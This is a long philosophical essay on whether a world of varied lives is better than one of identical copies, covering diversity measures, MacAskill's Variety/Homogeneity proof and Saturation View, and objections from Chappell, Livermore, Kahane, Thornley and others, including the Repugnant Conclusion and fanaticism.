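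This measure handles near-copies much better. If every pair of versions of the swim has a similarity of at least 0.99, the effective number can't be more than 1/0.99, or about 1.01, even with billions of versions. But a single mango among 53 billion swims adds almost nothing, whereas Weitzman's measure would count it in full. Leinster and Cobbold include a setting that gives rare kinds more weight, so anyone using their method has to decide how much rare kinds matter. Someone who wants every good thing to exist somewhere will give them more weight than someone who cares what most of the world is like.

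### Choosing a distance

All of these measures depend on judgements about how different things are. Livermore thinks some of these judgements are easy, such as that a horse's experiences are more like another horse's than a cat's, and more like a cat's than an octopus's. Biologists can also measure the distance between species by the time since their last common ancestor. Human lives and experiences have no obvious equivalent. Livermore suggests describing each experience by many features and comparing the descriptions mathematically, but somebody has to choose the features.

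We have to agree on a scale as well as an order. To use Leinster and Cobbold's measure with distances, we have to turn each distance d into a similarity, for example with the formula e^(−kd), where k sets the scale. If k is 0.1, Danish and Norwegian, at a distance of 1, have a similarity of about 0.90 and count as 1.05 languages when they are equally common. If k is 1, the same two languages have a similarity of about 0.37 and count as 1.46.

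The parameter s measures how readily shoppers swap one thing for another, which isn't always a guide to how alike the things are. A bus and a bicycle can both get someone to work, though the journeys feel quite different. A left shoe and a right shoe are almost the same object, yet no number of left shoes will replace a missing right one.

People also differ in what they notice. Most concertgoers would put early and late Haydn quartets close together, while a cellist who has played them all for thirty years might hear a large difference. A season of Haydn is quite varied if we use the cellist's distances but not if we use the average concertgoer's.

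## Whether a world of varied lives is better than a world of identical ones

A measure of variety can show that one world is more varied than another, but not that it is better. Someone who turns down Marta's million years of identical swims is deciding what she wants for herself, and she may not care whether a stranger on another planet has the same swim. To find out whether variety across lives matters, philosophers compare a world of varied lives with a world of identical ones, usually making the identical lives slightly happier.

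### Variety and Homogeneity

In a Forethought paper, the philosopher William MacAskill compares two worlds, which he calls Variety and Homogeneity. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives, and hardly any two of them are alike in body, personality, interests or achievements. Some are a little better off than others. Homogeneity has the same number of people, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety, with the same life history. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, but says he knows of no formal population axiology (a theory that ranks possible worlds by how good they are) that can explain why.

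Suppose Variety contains only a violinist, a farmer, a nurse and a mountaineer, with welfare levels of 10, 9, 9 and 8, while Homogeneity contains four copies of the violinist, all at 10. Homogeneity is better by 40 to 36 on the total view, which adds up everyone's welfare, and by 10 to 9 on the average view. Critical-level views count only the welfare above some fixed level, and if that level is 5, Homogeneity is better by 20 to 16. As Forethought points out, Homogeneity is better even on egalitarian views, because everyone in it is equally well off.

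MacAskill proves that this agreement is no accident. He uses two principles that almost all prominent views accept:

- Pareto: if the same people exist in two worlds, and one world is better for someone and worse for nobody, that world is better.
- Anonymity: if two worlds have the same number of people at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

Raising everyone in Variety to 10, while leaving their lives as different as before, gives a world MacAskill calls Variety*. Pareto implies that Variety* is better than Variety, since three people gain and nobody loses. Variety* and Homogeneity each have four people at 10, so Anonymity implies that they are equally good. Homogeneity must therefore be better than Variety.

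People who value variety can accept the use of Pareto here, because the farmer is still a farmer, only happier. They should object to Anonymity, which implies that nothing is lost when four copies replace four different lives. They can agree that the world would be just as good if the nurse and the farmer had been born into each other's lives. They need only deny that welfare levels are all that matters. MacAskill takes this kind of position, and still thinks a world's value might depend entirely on the individuals in it and what their lives are like.

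The proof therefore won't persuade anyone who already thinks variety matters, because it assumes Anonymity, which rules out that view. But it does show that they must give up Anonymity, a principle most theories share.

Nobody has yet had to choose between variety and welfare, because institutions that forced people to be alike have tended to make them worse off too. MacAskill thinks digital minds could change this. If they are possible, someone could search for the design that gets the most welfare out of a given amount of resources and then copy it perfectly. On almost every existing theory, the best future would then be a monoculture.

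### Angels, stones and endangered species

The idea that a mixture can be better than more of the best thing is old. Baum and Owe quote Thomas Aquinas's remark that even if an angel is better than a stone, two angels may not be better than an angel and a stone. Aquinas is denying that we can compare the pairs by adding up the value of each member, since two angels would then always be better.

Plato, Plotinus and Leibniz held versions of what the historian Arthur Lovejoy called the principle of plenitude. It says that a perfectly good and all-powerful god would create many forms of worthwhile life, not only the best one. This would explain why a god who could make angels also made beetles. The principle supports Variety less than it seems to, because an all-powerful god gives up nothing by adding beetles, whereas people with limited resources might have to create fewer of the best lives to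 make room for others. Aquinas's remark is more relevant because in his example a stone takes the place of an angel.

Hurka (1983) argues in *Value and population size* that adding people has more value when the population is small than when it is large. Sider (1991) explains in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?* that Hurka supports this with the example of endangered species. People work hard to save the last few members of a species simply because there are so few of them, and perhaps something similar is true of humans.

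Hurka's theory doesn't favour Variety, though. As Sider reads it, a world's value depends only on its average welfare and the size of its population. Variety and Homogeneity have equal populations and Homogeneity has the higher average, so Homogeneity is again better on this theory. A theory that favours Variety has to give additional people less weight because they resemble others, not because the population is already large. The example of endangered species fits this kind of theory better than it fits Hurka's, since people don't think the last ten tigers matter less because there are many sparrows.

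Both kinds of theory face an objection from James Hudson, which Sider discusses. Suppose someone creates a hermit who has a decent life and never affects anyone else. On Hurka's theory, whether this improves the world can depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, because their welfare determines whether the hermit raises or lowers the average. Hudson and Sider find this absurd.

Sider shows that a theory can give extra people less and less value without ever making it bad to add a good life. He lists people from the happiest down and divides each person's welfare by a number that grows along the list. If the number starts at 1 and doubles each time, two people with welfare 10 and a hermit with welfare 4 are worth 10 + 10/2 + 4/4 = 16, compared with 15 without the hermit. Sider doesn't endorse this theory, partly because it has extreme implications about how to distribute welfare. The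 amount the hermit adds also still depends on how many happier people have ever lived.

If copies count for less, the value of the hermit's life depends on whether some Egyptian once lived a life much like it. In a forum discussion of the Forethought paper, Tobias Häberli objects that lives on distant planets would then affect how much our actions matter, though we could probably never find out about those lives.

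Chappell (2011), in *Value Holism*, thinks this kind of dependence is common and acceptable. For example, laughter is good, but not at a funeral, and adding mediocre paintings to a collection of masterpieces may make the collection worse. He argues that we should judge a whole directly instead of adding up the value of its parts, and he considers a "diversity principle" by which less distinct things count for less.

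Chappell supports the principle with Nietzsche's idea of eternal recurrence, on which all of history repeats forever in exact detail. If every repetition had full value, it would matter enormously whether history repeats this way. He thinks people who doubt its importance must be discounting the repeats. They may also be unmoved because they can't do anything about it.

MacAskill argues that many other goods lose value when repeated. Michelangelo's *David* seems worth more than any replica of it, and the first journey to the South Pole seems a greater achievement than the thousandth. But a replica takes much less skill to design, and later explorers know that the journey is possible. Neither reason applies to the happiness of a person who is a copy. In the forum discussion, a commenter called JKM offers an example without these complications, in which a polar bear walks a route that no bear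 has walked before, without affecting anyone's welfare. JKM doesn't care that the walk is new, and many people would probably agree.

### Copied colonies

Livermore imagines a choice involving people much like us. A society plans to settle other stars with ships that will each become a permanent home for about a million people. Only frozen embryos can make the journey, so robots will raise the first generation. The society can split one set of a million embryos into identical twins and send the same set on every ship. It can instead send different embryos on each ship, but then it could build far fewer ships.

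There are practical reasons to send different embryos. Varied colonies are less likely to all fail at once, and colonists might find their projects less worthwhile if they knew others were doing the same things. Livermore removes these reasons by assuming that the extra ships more than make up for the added risk and that the colonists don't mind having copies. The identical colonies then contain more welfare in total, but he thinks we still have some reason to prefer the different ones. He calls his position heteric welfarism, after the Greek word for "different". On this view, more welfare and a greater variety of experiences each make a world better.

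Copied colonies are a less extreme case than Homogeneity, because each colony contains a million different people. Someone could object to a world of identical violinists without objecting to copied colonies. A reader of MacAskill's follow-up to the Forethought paper suggests that a good life may require relationships with people unlike oneself. If so, the happiest possible world would contain copies of whole communities, perhaps of an improved Earth, and the reader doesn't think this would obviously be worse than a more varied world.

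Livermore also shows that variety within lives and variety across lives can conflict. Suppose Abe, Betty and Caleb have three days each, and together they will spend three days sailing, three playing music and three gardening. If each person spends one day on each activity, every life is varied but all three lives are the same. Alternatively, Abe could spend one day on each activity, Betty could sail for one day and play music for two, and Caleb could sail for one day and garden for two. Their lives would then differ, but Betty's and Caleb's would be less varied.

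Both arrangements contain the same nine days of activity, and whether the second is more varied depends on whether we compare lives or experiences. Livermore prefers to compare lives, because it is hard to say where one experience ends and the next begins. MacAskill's theory compares experiences by default. The choice matters for the thousand copies who live through the same eventful century, because they all have the same kind of life but it includes many kinds of experience.

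### Being one of many

Kahane (2024), in *Individuality as Difference*, argues that uniformity is bad for the people who live in it. He imagines a crowd of people, the Identicals, who have the same bodies, personalities and pasts, and even the same passing thoughts. Nobody made them this way or forces them to stay alike. They live as they see fit and enjoy their lives. Kahane thinks their lives are still badly wrong because none of them is a distinct individual.

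Kahane gives a reason to think that being identical is a loss to each of the Identicals and not just to the world. If one Identical among thousands became very different, the world would be only slightly more varied, but the change would be momentous for that person. He doubts that we should promote variety when it benefits no one, or that it would be better to make the Identicals different if that were worse for them.

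If Kahane is right, the people in Homogeneity are worse off than they seem, because the welfare scores leave out the value of being distinct. We could then prefer Variety because its people are better off, without giving up Pareto or Anonymity. This makes a monoculture less attractive but doesn't rule it out. If being distinct is only one good among many, a copied life could be so pleasant that everyone would still be better off living it.

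It also implies that people can be worse off because of others they will never meet. Having one double in another galaxy needn't harm a woman on Earth, since she would still differ from most people. But if trillions of copies of her came into existence there, she might lose her individuality without noticing any change. Anyone who thinks that something can harm a person only by affecting her experience will reject this.

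### Living every life once

MacAskill also argues that what people want within one life should guide what they want across lives. He draws on the philosophers C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare, who judged outcomes impartially by imagining living through all the lives in a world, a method sometimes called "live every life once". Someone who lived every life in Homogeneity would go through the same one an astronomical number of times. If she would rather live many different lives, this is a reason to think Variety is better.

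In the follow-up to the Forethought paper, MacAskill adds that utilitarians have long denied that the boundaries between people are morally fundamental. He suggests that we may all be living one life, morally speaking, but admits that this is a poetic way of putting it and that he wouldn't want to rely too heavily on the metaphysics.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because the imagined person wouldn't remember one life while living the next. She is like Marta, whose memory resets after every swim. Nothing in Marta's million years could build on anything else, and the lives of strangers who never meet don't build on each other either, however much they differ. So only the part of the wish for variety that doesn't depend on memory can apply across many lives as well as within one.

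How much value an experience keeps when it is repeated may depend on the activity. If someone eats an ice cream, forgets it and eats another of the same flavour, the two may be worth nearly twice as much as one. But if a composer writes a song, forgets it and spends a year writing the same song again, the year seems wasted. A world of identical lives might therefore lose little value from repeated pleasures but much more from repeated creative work.

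People also want some things in their lives to stay the same. Most would rather be married to one person for fifty years than to fifty people for a year each. If wishes about a single life carry over to many lives, they give us a reason to want different people to share some things, such as a religion or a set of customs. So even if we accept the method, it doesn't always favour variety.

### How much variety might be worth

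Baum and Owe use three thought experiments to test whether variety has final value, and how much. In the first, the space capsule, they choose a mixed load. They would still hope for one if a random process filled the capsule. They extend the test to people, even to three violent bank robbers, and prefer a racially diverse group as long as everyone's life goes equally well.

The second thought experiment involves a box that makes whatever is put in it as diverse as possible and changes nothing else. To Baum and Owe, more of a good thing seems better, but extreme diversity may be too disjointed, like a messy painting. They favour more diversity, though without much confidence. They suspect that the appeal of moderation comes partly from taste and partly from practical experience, such as knowing that too many species can harm an ecosystem.

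What the box should do depends on how we define diversity. Given a hundred objects, Baum and Owe would choose 80 to 90 kinds instead of a hundred, so that some kinds had more members than others. They think having exactly one of each kind would make the overall pattern too uniform.

The third is the genie that could fill the cosmos with copies of a single pattern. Baum and Owe would give diversity only a tiebreaking role or a small weight, so neither would sacrifice much wellbeing to avoid the repetition. They conclude firmly that many kinds of diversity have final value, and more tentatively that this value is weak compared with other values.

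Using variety only as a tiebreaker would almost never prevent a monoculture, because an optimiser that can search every possible arrangement of matter will rarely find two that are exactly equal in value. If everyone's wellbeing were 10, the tiebreaker would favour a world with a violinist, a farmer, a nurse and a mountaineer over one with four identical violinists. But if the identical violinists were each at 10.001, the optimiser would choose their world instead.

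Giving variety a small weight can make a world of varied lives better than a world of identical ones, but only if the best kind of life is not much better than the alternatives. Suppose full variety is worth an extra 2% of a world's welfare, and each copy of the best life has a welfare of 10. Varied lives averaging 9.9 would make a better world than the copies, since 9.9 × 1.02 is about 10.1, but varied lives averaging 9 would make a worse one, since 9 × 1.02 is about 9.2.

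The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel seems to value variety more highly. In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), he asks what we would hope for on a planet we will never see, on the far side of the galaxy. He expects readers to prefer life to bare rock, reefs and rainforests to microbes, and a range of opinions to unanimity. He says he hasn't argued for these preferences and only hopes readers already share them. Many readers will, but a rainforest is not only more varied than a layer of microbes; it also contains animals that can feel. Schwitzgebel also doesn't ask how much happiness the planet's inhabitants should give up to be different from one another.

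### Whether anyone has to benefit

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and benefits nobody.

The objection is sharper if the two people are in sealed rooms and will never meet or learn of each other. In one world, one of them has an hour-long massage while the other eats a wonderful meal. In another, both eat the meal. The massage and the meal are equally good for whoever has them, so neither person has any reason to prefer one world to the other. Someone who values variety across experiences must still say that the world with the massage is better.

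Now suppose the massage is slightly less enjoyable than the meal. If variety is more than a tiebreaker, the massage must still be the better choice when the loss of enjoyment is small enough. One person then has a worse hour for the sake of variety that neither person will ever notice.

Livermore accepts these implications and separates two principles that they violate. The first is that two worlds are equally good if everyone has the same welfare in both. Anyone who gives variety any weight has to reject this. The second is that a world is better if someone is better off and nobody is worse off. People who value variety can keep this principle only if they treat variety as a tiebreaker. Livermore would still apply both principles to worlds that are equally diverse.

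Variety and equality are both patterns that people needn't notice, so a defender of variety might compare the two. But equality has a connection to people's welfare that variety lacks. Changing two people's welfare from 2 and 10 to 6 and 6 makes one better off and the other worse off, whereas replacing a meal with an equally good massage doesn't change anyone's welfare.

MacAskill gives two replies in the follow-up to the Forethought paper. One is that a strict Pareto principle also rules out any value in art, knowledge or nature beyond what they do for people's welfare. This will persuade people who already believe in such value, but Thornley's supporters can deny that it exists.

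MacAskill's other reply returns to choices within a life. A woman who chooses many different experiences will sometimes have one that isn't the best available, but it would be a mistake for her to complain about that moment if her life as a whole is richer. However, she benefits from the richer life, whereas nobody's life includes what happens in both sealed rooms. The reply works only if we take seriously the idea that we are all living one life.

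Chappell has a better answer, at least to total utilitarians. Suppose a society could create a billion happy people and decides not to. Total utilitarians think this makes the world worse. But it isn't worse for the billion people, because they never exist, and it may not be worse for anyone else. So they must accept that one world can be better than another without being better for any particular person, and they can't dismiss variety merely because it benefits no one.

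They can still say that the billion people would have had welfare, while nobody would ever have the variety. Chappell allows them to say this, but regards it as one theory of value among others, not as independent support for Pareto. That seems right. The sealed rooms example shows that valuing variety across lives can mean giving up welfare. People who think that only welfare matters will find this unacceptable, but the example doesn't establish that they are right.

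### Rare lives and common ones

Valuing variety might also mean treating some people as more important than others. In Livermore's Lifesaving Medicine case, there is enough medicine to save either the members of a small group with a rare culture or the same number of people from a large, uniform group. If variety of experience matters, we have a reason to save the small group.

Livermore considers defending this preference as a kind of insurance. People who didn't yet know how their lives would go might agree to give extra help to anyone who turned out to be poor or sick. But it is unclear why they would agree to give extra help to people with unusual experiences, who may be rich and powerful. He concludes that insurance doesn't justify the preference, and that respect for people as equals may be important enough to override variety here.

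He thinks variety is a stronger consideration in decisions about who will exist. In his Fertility Treatment case, a scarce treatment could help members of either group have children. Giving it to the smaller group would add more to the variety of future lives. The would-be parents in the larger group would lose something, but nobody would die.

This distinction would also limit what variety can justify in a world of copies. Suppose we can rescue either eleven identical people or ten different ones. The eleven could argue that there are more of them and that each wants to live as much as anyone else does. Someone might agree and still prefer to create the ten if none of these people existed yet.

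### Boredom and hedging

Some critics think the preference for Variety is just a mistake about what the example assumes. In the forum discussion of the Forethought paper, Paolo Lammens argues that people imagine being bored in Homogeneity even though its inhabitants aren't. The welfare scores already include any harm that sameness does to them, so marking the world down for sameness counts that harm twice. He adds that people can't imagine an experience that never becomes boring, because they have never had one.

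MacAskill answers that Homogeneity still seems worse to him after he sets aside the usefulness of variety. But Lammens would expect that, since on his account people can't set boredom aside just by deciding to. Baum and Owe's capsule is better evidence, because the cups and shoes inside can't get bored and nobody will ever open it. Even so, readers may picture themselves looking inside, so their own boredom could still affect their judgment.

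MacAskill also considers whether the preference for variety is really a hedge against uncertainty about what makes a life good. A mixture of lives is more likely to include some good ones. Suppose only one of ten possible kinds of life is good, and we can't tell which. If everyone lives the same kind, there is a 10% chance that all the lives are good. If we divide people equally among the ten kinds, a tenth of the lives are certain to be good. The expected number of good lives is the same in both cases, so this uncertainty favours variety only if we prefer the guaranteed tenth to a 10% chance that all the lives are good.

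Hedging is a sensible reason to avoid a monoculture in practice, but it doesn't give variety final value. If we knew for certain that the violinist's life was the best one, we would have nothing to hedge against, and someone who still preferred Variety would need another reason.

### Whether a copy adds anything

In his 2006 paper "Quantity of experience", Bostrom discussed whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or only one. He argued against the view that they have only one, which he called Unification. In a passage Chappell quotes, he thought it odd that what someone's brain produces should depend on brains in "faraway galaxies".

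Suppose a man burns his hand while an exact duplicate of his brain, far away, goes through the same thing. If the two brains share one pain, relieving the man's pain doesn't reduce the number of pains in the universe, because the duplicate still has it. Most people would find this hard to believe.

Chappell's diversity principle differs from unification because it concerns the value of experiences rather than their number. Someone can hold that the man and his duplicate have two separate pains but give the second one less weight. This view also has disturbing implications. If hens in factory farms have nearly identical experiences, their total suffering might matter less than it would if their experiences varied more. The view might also imply that torturing a billion people is no worse than torturing one.

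Chappell replies that we judge the torture case by thinking of ordinary people, who have different memories and thoughts. He suggests imagining duplicate brains in vats that always have exactly the same experiences, and thinks it is then less clear that the number of victims matters. But each victim's pain is just as bad for that victim, even if others have the same experience. Livermore avoids the problem by counting variety only among good experiences and giving suffering the same weight whether it is common or rare.

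Chappell proposes a test that doesn't involve suffering, in which a digital person is about to split into a hundred copies. Ninety-five will have the same future, and the other five will each have a different one. Someone who would rather improve the five different futures than the one shared by ninety-five copies is strongly committed to the diversity principle. Chappell leaves open whether the proportions should matter. We might care more about the future that 95% of the copies will have, without caring whether there are a hundred copies or a thousand.

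Unification counts against a world of exact copies, but MacAskill points out in the follow-up to the Forethought paper that combining it with the total view doesn't lead to a varied world. Under Unification, a trillion exact copies of a blissful life would contain only one life's worth of bliss. Scott Alexander uses this idea in his short story "Answer to Job", in which God explains that two people whose experience consists entirely of bliss are just one person. But a copy who sees a slightly different shade of colour on a background object adds almost as much value as the original did. On the total view, the best future would then contain a huge number of almost identical lives, differing only in unimportant details.

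We can rule that future out only if the value of an additional life depends on how similar it is to others, not just on whether it is an exact copy. A life that differs from an existing one only in the colour of a curtain should then add barely more value than an exact copy. We would also have to decide which differences matter most. Chappell thinks differences in people's goals and ways of life matter more than differences in hair colour or location, but he doesn't work out the details.

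## The Saturation View: a theory in which near-copies add less and less

Chappell leaves open how much a near-copy of an existing life should add to the world. MacAskill proposed an answer, the Saturation View, in an April 2026 draft published by Forethought that grew out of work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. On this view, each further experience of the same kind improves the world a little less than the one before, and the total value any one kind can contribute has a ceiling. Experiences of one kind also count partly toward the ceilings of similar kinds, so a near-copy adds hardly more than an exact copy would.

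Suppose there are only two types of experience, lake swims and string quartets, and they have nothing in common. Suppose also that a type with x units of welfare in total adds x/(x + 1) to the value of the world. A world with ten units of swimming and no music then has a value of 10/11, or about 0.91, and more swimming alone could never raise it to 1. Five units of each give 5/6 + 5/6, or about 1.67. Five units of swimming and three of music give 5/6 + 3/4, or about 1.58, so this mixed world is still far better than the world of swims, despite containing 20% less welfare.

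Variety matters much less when there is little welfare. A tenth of a unit of swimming is worth about 0.091, and dividing that amount equally between swimming and music raises the value only to 0.095. MacAskill wants the theory to value small populations almost exactly as the total view does.

### The formula

In the full theory, types form a continuous space. MacAskill compares it to a colour wheel with a tiny lamp at every point. Each experience sends current to the lamp at its own point and to the lamps nearby. As the current rises, a lamp brightens by less and less and never quite reaches its maximum. The value of a world is the total brightness of the wheel, minus a separate total for suffering:

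V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s)

- s is a point in the space of types, and the integrals add up the whole space, with μ giving the size of each region.
- I⁺(s) is the positive intensity at s, meaning how much good experience there is at or near that type. I⁻(s) is the same for bad experience.
- φ turns intensity into brightness. It starts at 0, rises ever more slowly and approaches 1.
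- C(s) is the ceiling at s, the most value that type can contribute. The ceilings must add up to a finite total.

In the default version, the positive intensity at s is

I⁺(s) = the sum, over every experience i with positive welfare, of uᵢ × κ(d(tᵢ, s)/R(uᵢ))

Here uᵢ is the experience's welfare, tᵢ is its type and d is the distance between two types. R is how far an experience with welfare uᵢ reaches across the space. The weight κ is 1 at the experience's own type and falls to 0 at the edge of its reach.

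An experience's type includes whether it is joyful or awed, whether it is visual or auditory, how complex it is and what it is about. Its welfare is not part of its type, so a pleasant swim and an ecstatic one can be of the same type.

The trivial variations that were a problem for Unification sit at almost the same point and cover almost the same region, so creating billions of them adds little more value than creating exact copies.

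### A grid with nine types

MacAskill illustrates the theory with a three-by-three grid in which each cell represents a type of experience. The eight outer cells are for experiences with substantial welfare, good or bad. The middle cell is for experiences that are barely good or barely bad, with welfare between −0.01 and 0.01. An outer experience spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and every cell touching it, including diagonally, so a corner experience covers four cells and one in the middle of a side covers six. A middle experience puts all its welfare in the middle cell. Every cell has a ceiling of 1, and φ(x) is again x/(x + 1).

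One of MacAskill's sample populations has two red experiences with welfare 3 and 5, a purple one with welfare 6 and a turquoise one with welfare −4. Suppose red and turquoise are corners, and purple is a side cell next to red. Red's 8 units of welfare add 2 to each of four cells, and purple's 6 units add 1 to each of six cells, including those four. The four shared cells therefore have a positive intensity of 3 and a brightness of 0.75 each, and the other two have an intensity of 1 and a brightness of 0.5 each, so the total positive brightness is 4. Turquoise adds 1 unit of negative intensity to each of four cells, which gives a brightness of 0.5 each and a negative total of 2. The world is worth 4 − 2 = 2.

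A world with only one type can add value to at most six cells, so its total value stays below 6 however many happy copies it contains. A world that uses every outer type can approach 9. For example, 600 units of a single side type put 100 into each of six cells and are worth about 5.94, while the same 600 divided equally among the eight outer types are worth about 8.85. Even 60 units divided this way are worth about 7.71, which is more than any world with only one type can reach.

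On the grid, then, a varied world can be better than a uniform one with a million times as much welfare. Many people who prefer Variety to Homogeneity would reject a tradeoff anywhere near that large. Baum and Owe, for instance, would give diversity at most a small weight.

### How quickly copies lose value

MacAskill doesn't intend the full theory to be this harsh on ordinary populations. He suggests that value should rise almost in proportion to welfare until a region is very crowded. One function that does this is

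φ(x) = x/(1 + xᵏ)^(1/k)

With k at 10, a type that is halfway to its ceiling has lost only about one part in 10,000 of the value it would have had without a ceiling. With x/(x + 1), it has lost half. MacAskill suggests it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to get a type halfway to its ceiling. In the follow-up to the Forethought paper, he says two identical blissful lives are a lot better than one.

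A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether they had less moral worth than other people because their identical twin had led a very similar life. On these assumptions, the twin would make almost no difference to the value of the reader's experiences, and only an astronomical number of such twins would matter.

*Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) discounts copies much faster. It asks what an AI system that can be copied and deleted has reason to care about, so it measures value to one agent rather than the value of a world. It divides the credit for each piece of the agent's identity equally among everyone who carries that piece. A thousand identical copies with equal wellbeing therefore count for as much as one, and the agent loses nothing important if 999 of them are shut down.

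How much the Saturation View penalises copies also depends on how finely it divides experience. Another reader of the newsletter imagines a "master of all trades" whose life includes friendship, athletics, scholarship and art, and asks what is wrong with copying that life forever. MacAskill prefers to assign types to experiences rather than to whole lives. On the grid, copies of a life with joys of all eight outer types would approach 9, so nothing would be wrong with copying it.

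But MacAskill thinks a realistic grid would need at least trillions of trillions of cells. If each second of an eighty-year life were of a different type and lit its own cell, that life would light about one part in 400 trillion of a map with a trillion trillion cells. Copying that life would leave nearly all of the map unlit. The reader worries that filling such a fine map amounts to collecting permutations, since many of its distinctions may not matter to anybody.

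### Blocking the Repugnant Conclusion

MacAskill wants the theory both to rule out monocultures and to avoid what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion in 1984. As the Uehiro Centre explains, this is the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. The total view implies this because ten billion people with a welfare of 100 have a trillion units in total, and any population of more than a million billion people with a welfare of 0.001 has more.

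Even people who reject the total view can reach this conclusion through small steps that each look like an improvement. *Acts and Outcomes* (Parfit 1996) restates the problem by starting with a happy population and adding a group whose lives are worth living but less good. Most people would say the addition doesn't make things worse. MacAskill's version also improves the lives of the original people. Suppose ten people have a welfare of 10. We raise them all to 11 and add ten more people at 1. Then we redistribute so that all twenty have 7, which increases both the average and equality. If both steps are improvements, twenty people at 7 are better than ten at 10. Repeating the steps eventually leads to an enormous population with lives barely worth living.

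MacAskill objects that either step can destroy variety, and he accepts each one only when it leaves everyone's type unchanged. Suppose a huge population fills all the outer types on the grid, making the world worth almost 9. Improving everyone's welfare and adding 10¹⁰⁰ barely good experiences in the middle cell makes the world slightly better. But a world of only barely good experiences cannot be as varied, because such experiences exist only in the middle cell. However many there are, they are worth less than 1 in total, so the final step is unavailable.

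The crucial assumption is what MacAskill calls low-welfare confinement. It requires that barely good experiences, even in the best possible arrangement, could never provide as much value as better ones could. The ceiling on value matters too. A reader of the newsletter asks why value shouldn't rise like a logarithm, ever more slowly but without limit. If it did, a world with an intensity of 10⁵⁰ in all nine cells would be worth no more than one with an intensity of 10⁴⁵⁰ in the middle cell alone, and the Repugnant Conclusion would return with larger numbers.

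Even with the ceiling, the theory might still rank a large enough population with barely good lives above the ten billion people in Parfit's example. MacAskill shows only that some world of excellent lives is better than every world of barely good ones, and the excellent world may have to be vast and varied. On the grid, one good experience of a side type with a welfare of 1 is worth about 0.86. Enough barely good experiences in the middle cell are worth more than that, because their combined value approaches 1.

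The same could happen on a realistic map. Ten billion lives could cover at most about one part in 40,000 of a map with a trillion trillion equally valuable cells, even if no two seconds of those lives were alike. If barely good experiences could fill a region worth a thousandth of the map's total value, a large enough number of them would be better than those ten billion lives. MacAskill could avoid this by lowering that region's ceiling further, but he would then need a reason for setting it so low.

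### Whether barely good experiences can be varied

MacAskill defends low-welfare confinement in two ways. First, he says that the map of types represents which kinds of variety are worth having, rather than anything independent of ethics, and that we should draw it to match our considered moral judgements, including the judgement that the Repugnant Conclusion is repugnant. Second, he says that a future of only barely good experiences would lack everything truly wonderful, which seems a terrible loss even before we compare it with anything else.

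In the forum discussion of the Forethought paper, Lammens calls the assumption an ad hoc patch. He finds it just as plausible that barely good lives could take more forms than excellent ones. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects more broadly to a map fitted to a theorist's own intuitions. It argues that people discover what is worth wanting by living in different ways and arguing about the results, and that no formula can do this for them in advance.

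Philosophers often adjust their theories to fit particular judgements, and they can reasonably do so. But if MacAskill draws the map to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, then avoiding it is no evidence that his theory is true. It shows only that these judgements are consistent with each other.

His other defence, meant as independent support, is that the range of barely positive welfare is tiny compared with everything above it, so it should contain much less variety. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that welfare is not part of an experience's type, because a narrow range of welfare could still include a mild version of every type.

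His better argument is that some types of experience have no mild version. A bicycle ride can be anywhere from wonderful to barely pleasant, but a creative insight or a sense of the sublime can't be almost neutral. If many types are like this, barely good experiences can't cover much of the range of types. But plenty of types seem more like the bicycle ride. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the Forethought follow-up notes that if every type allows low welfare, the Repugnant Conclusion comes back.

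MacAskill could also try to avoid the problem by letting barely good experiences light a much smaller area than better ones, which his formula allows. But enough of them, spread densely, could still cover the whole map. To prevent this, he would have to limit how densely they can be spread, and it is unclear what would impose that limit.

### Lives of great ups and downs

A life can also be barely worth living because its joys only just outweigh its miseries. Such lives could contain every kind of joy, so a reader of the newsletter objects that, under the Saturation View, enough of them would still be better than a billion marvellous lives.

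MacAskill accepts this conclusion if types apply to experiences, and says he doesn't find it repugnant. He is commissioning research on whether most people agree. He could avoid the conclusion by applying types to whole lives instead and denying that these turbulent lives are varied in a way that matters. But then the theory would imply that we should help existing people with very unusual lives before people with ordinary lives, even if those with ordinary lives were worse off and we could help them more.

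The problem gets worse when the theory treats good and bad experiences symmetrically, as it does by default. Suppose each person has 10 units of joy, divided among all eight outer types of the grid, and 10.01 units of pain of a single corner type, so every life is slightly worse than nothing. As the population grows, the joys' total value approaches 9, but the pains subtract at most 4 because they light only four cells. The world's value therefore approaches 5, while a world of blissful copies of a single corner type is always worth less than 4. On a map with trillions of trillions of cells, one type of pain could cancel only a tiny fraction of the possible value, so a world of lives not worth living could come close to the best value possible.

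If the pains were as varied as the joys, the two would cancel almost completely. The result therefore depends on the ceiling for each type of suffering, and one can accept lives that are barely worth living without having to accept lives that are not worth living.

*The Reified Referent*, a later critique, raises the concern that valuing variety would encourage people to seek a wider range of highs and lows, and so risk more severe suffering. MacAskill's theory doesn't directly reward a wider range, since a different level of welfare isn't a new type. It could still reward it indirectly if some valuable types exist only in lives that include great distress.

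### Tiny chances of enormous value

On the total view, someone who maximises expected value may have to give up a guaranteed utopia for a tiny chance of something larger, because a big enough prize makes up for any chance, however small. Philosophers call this fanaticism.

A ceiling prevents it because no prize can have unlimited value. If a guaranteed outcome is worth V(B) and the ceiling is V_max, a gamble that yields nothing when it fails can be better only if its chance of success is greater than V(B)/V_max. On the grid, where the ceiling is 9, anyone with a guaranteed world worth 8 should refuse any gamble with less than an 8/9 chance of success.

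MacAskill uses the ceiling to answer a well-known argument for fanaticism. Trading a guaranteed good outcome for a 99.9% chance of ten times as much welfare seems worthwhile, and so does each further trade on the same terms. But after 50,000 trades, the chance of getting anything is about 2 in 10²². On the Saturation View, the trades stop being worthwhile once more welfare can only mean more near-copies. In the grid example, a 99.9% chance of a world worth nearly 9 is better than a guaranteed world worth 8.9, but worse than one worth 8.995, because 0.999 × 9 is only 8.991.

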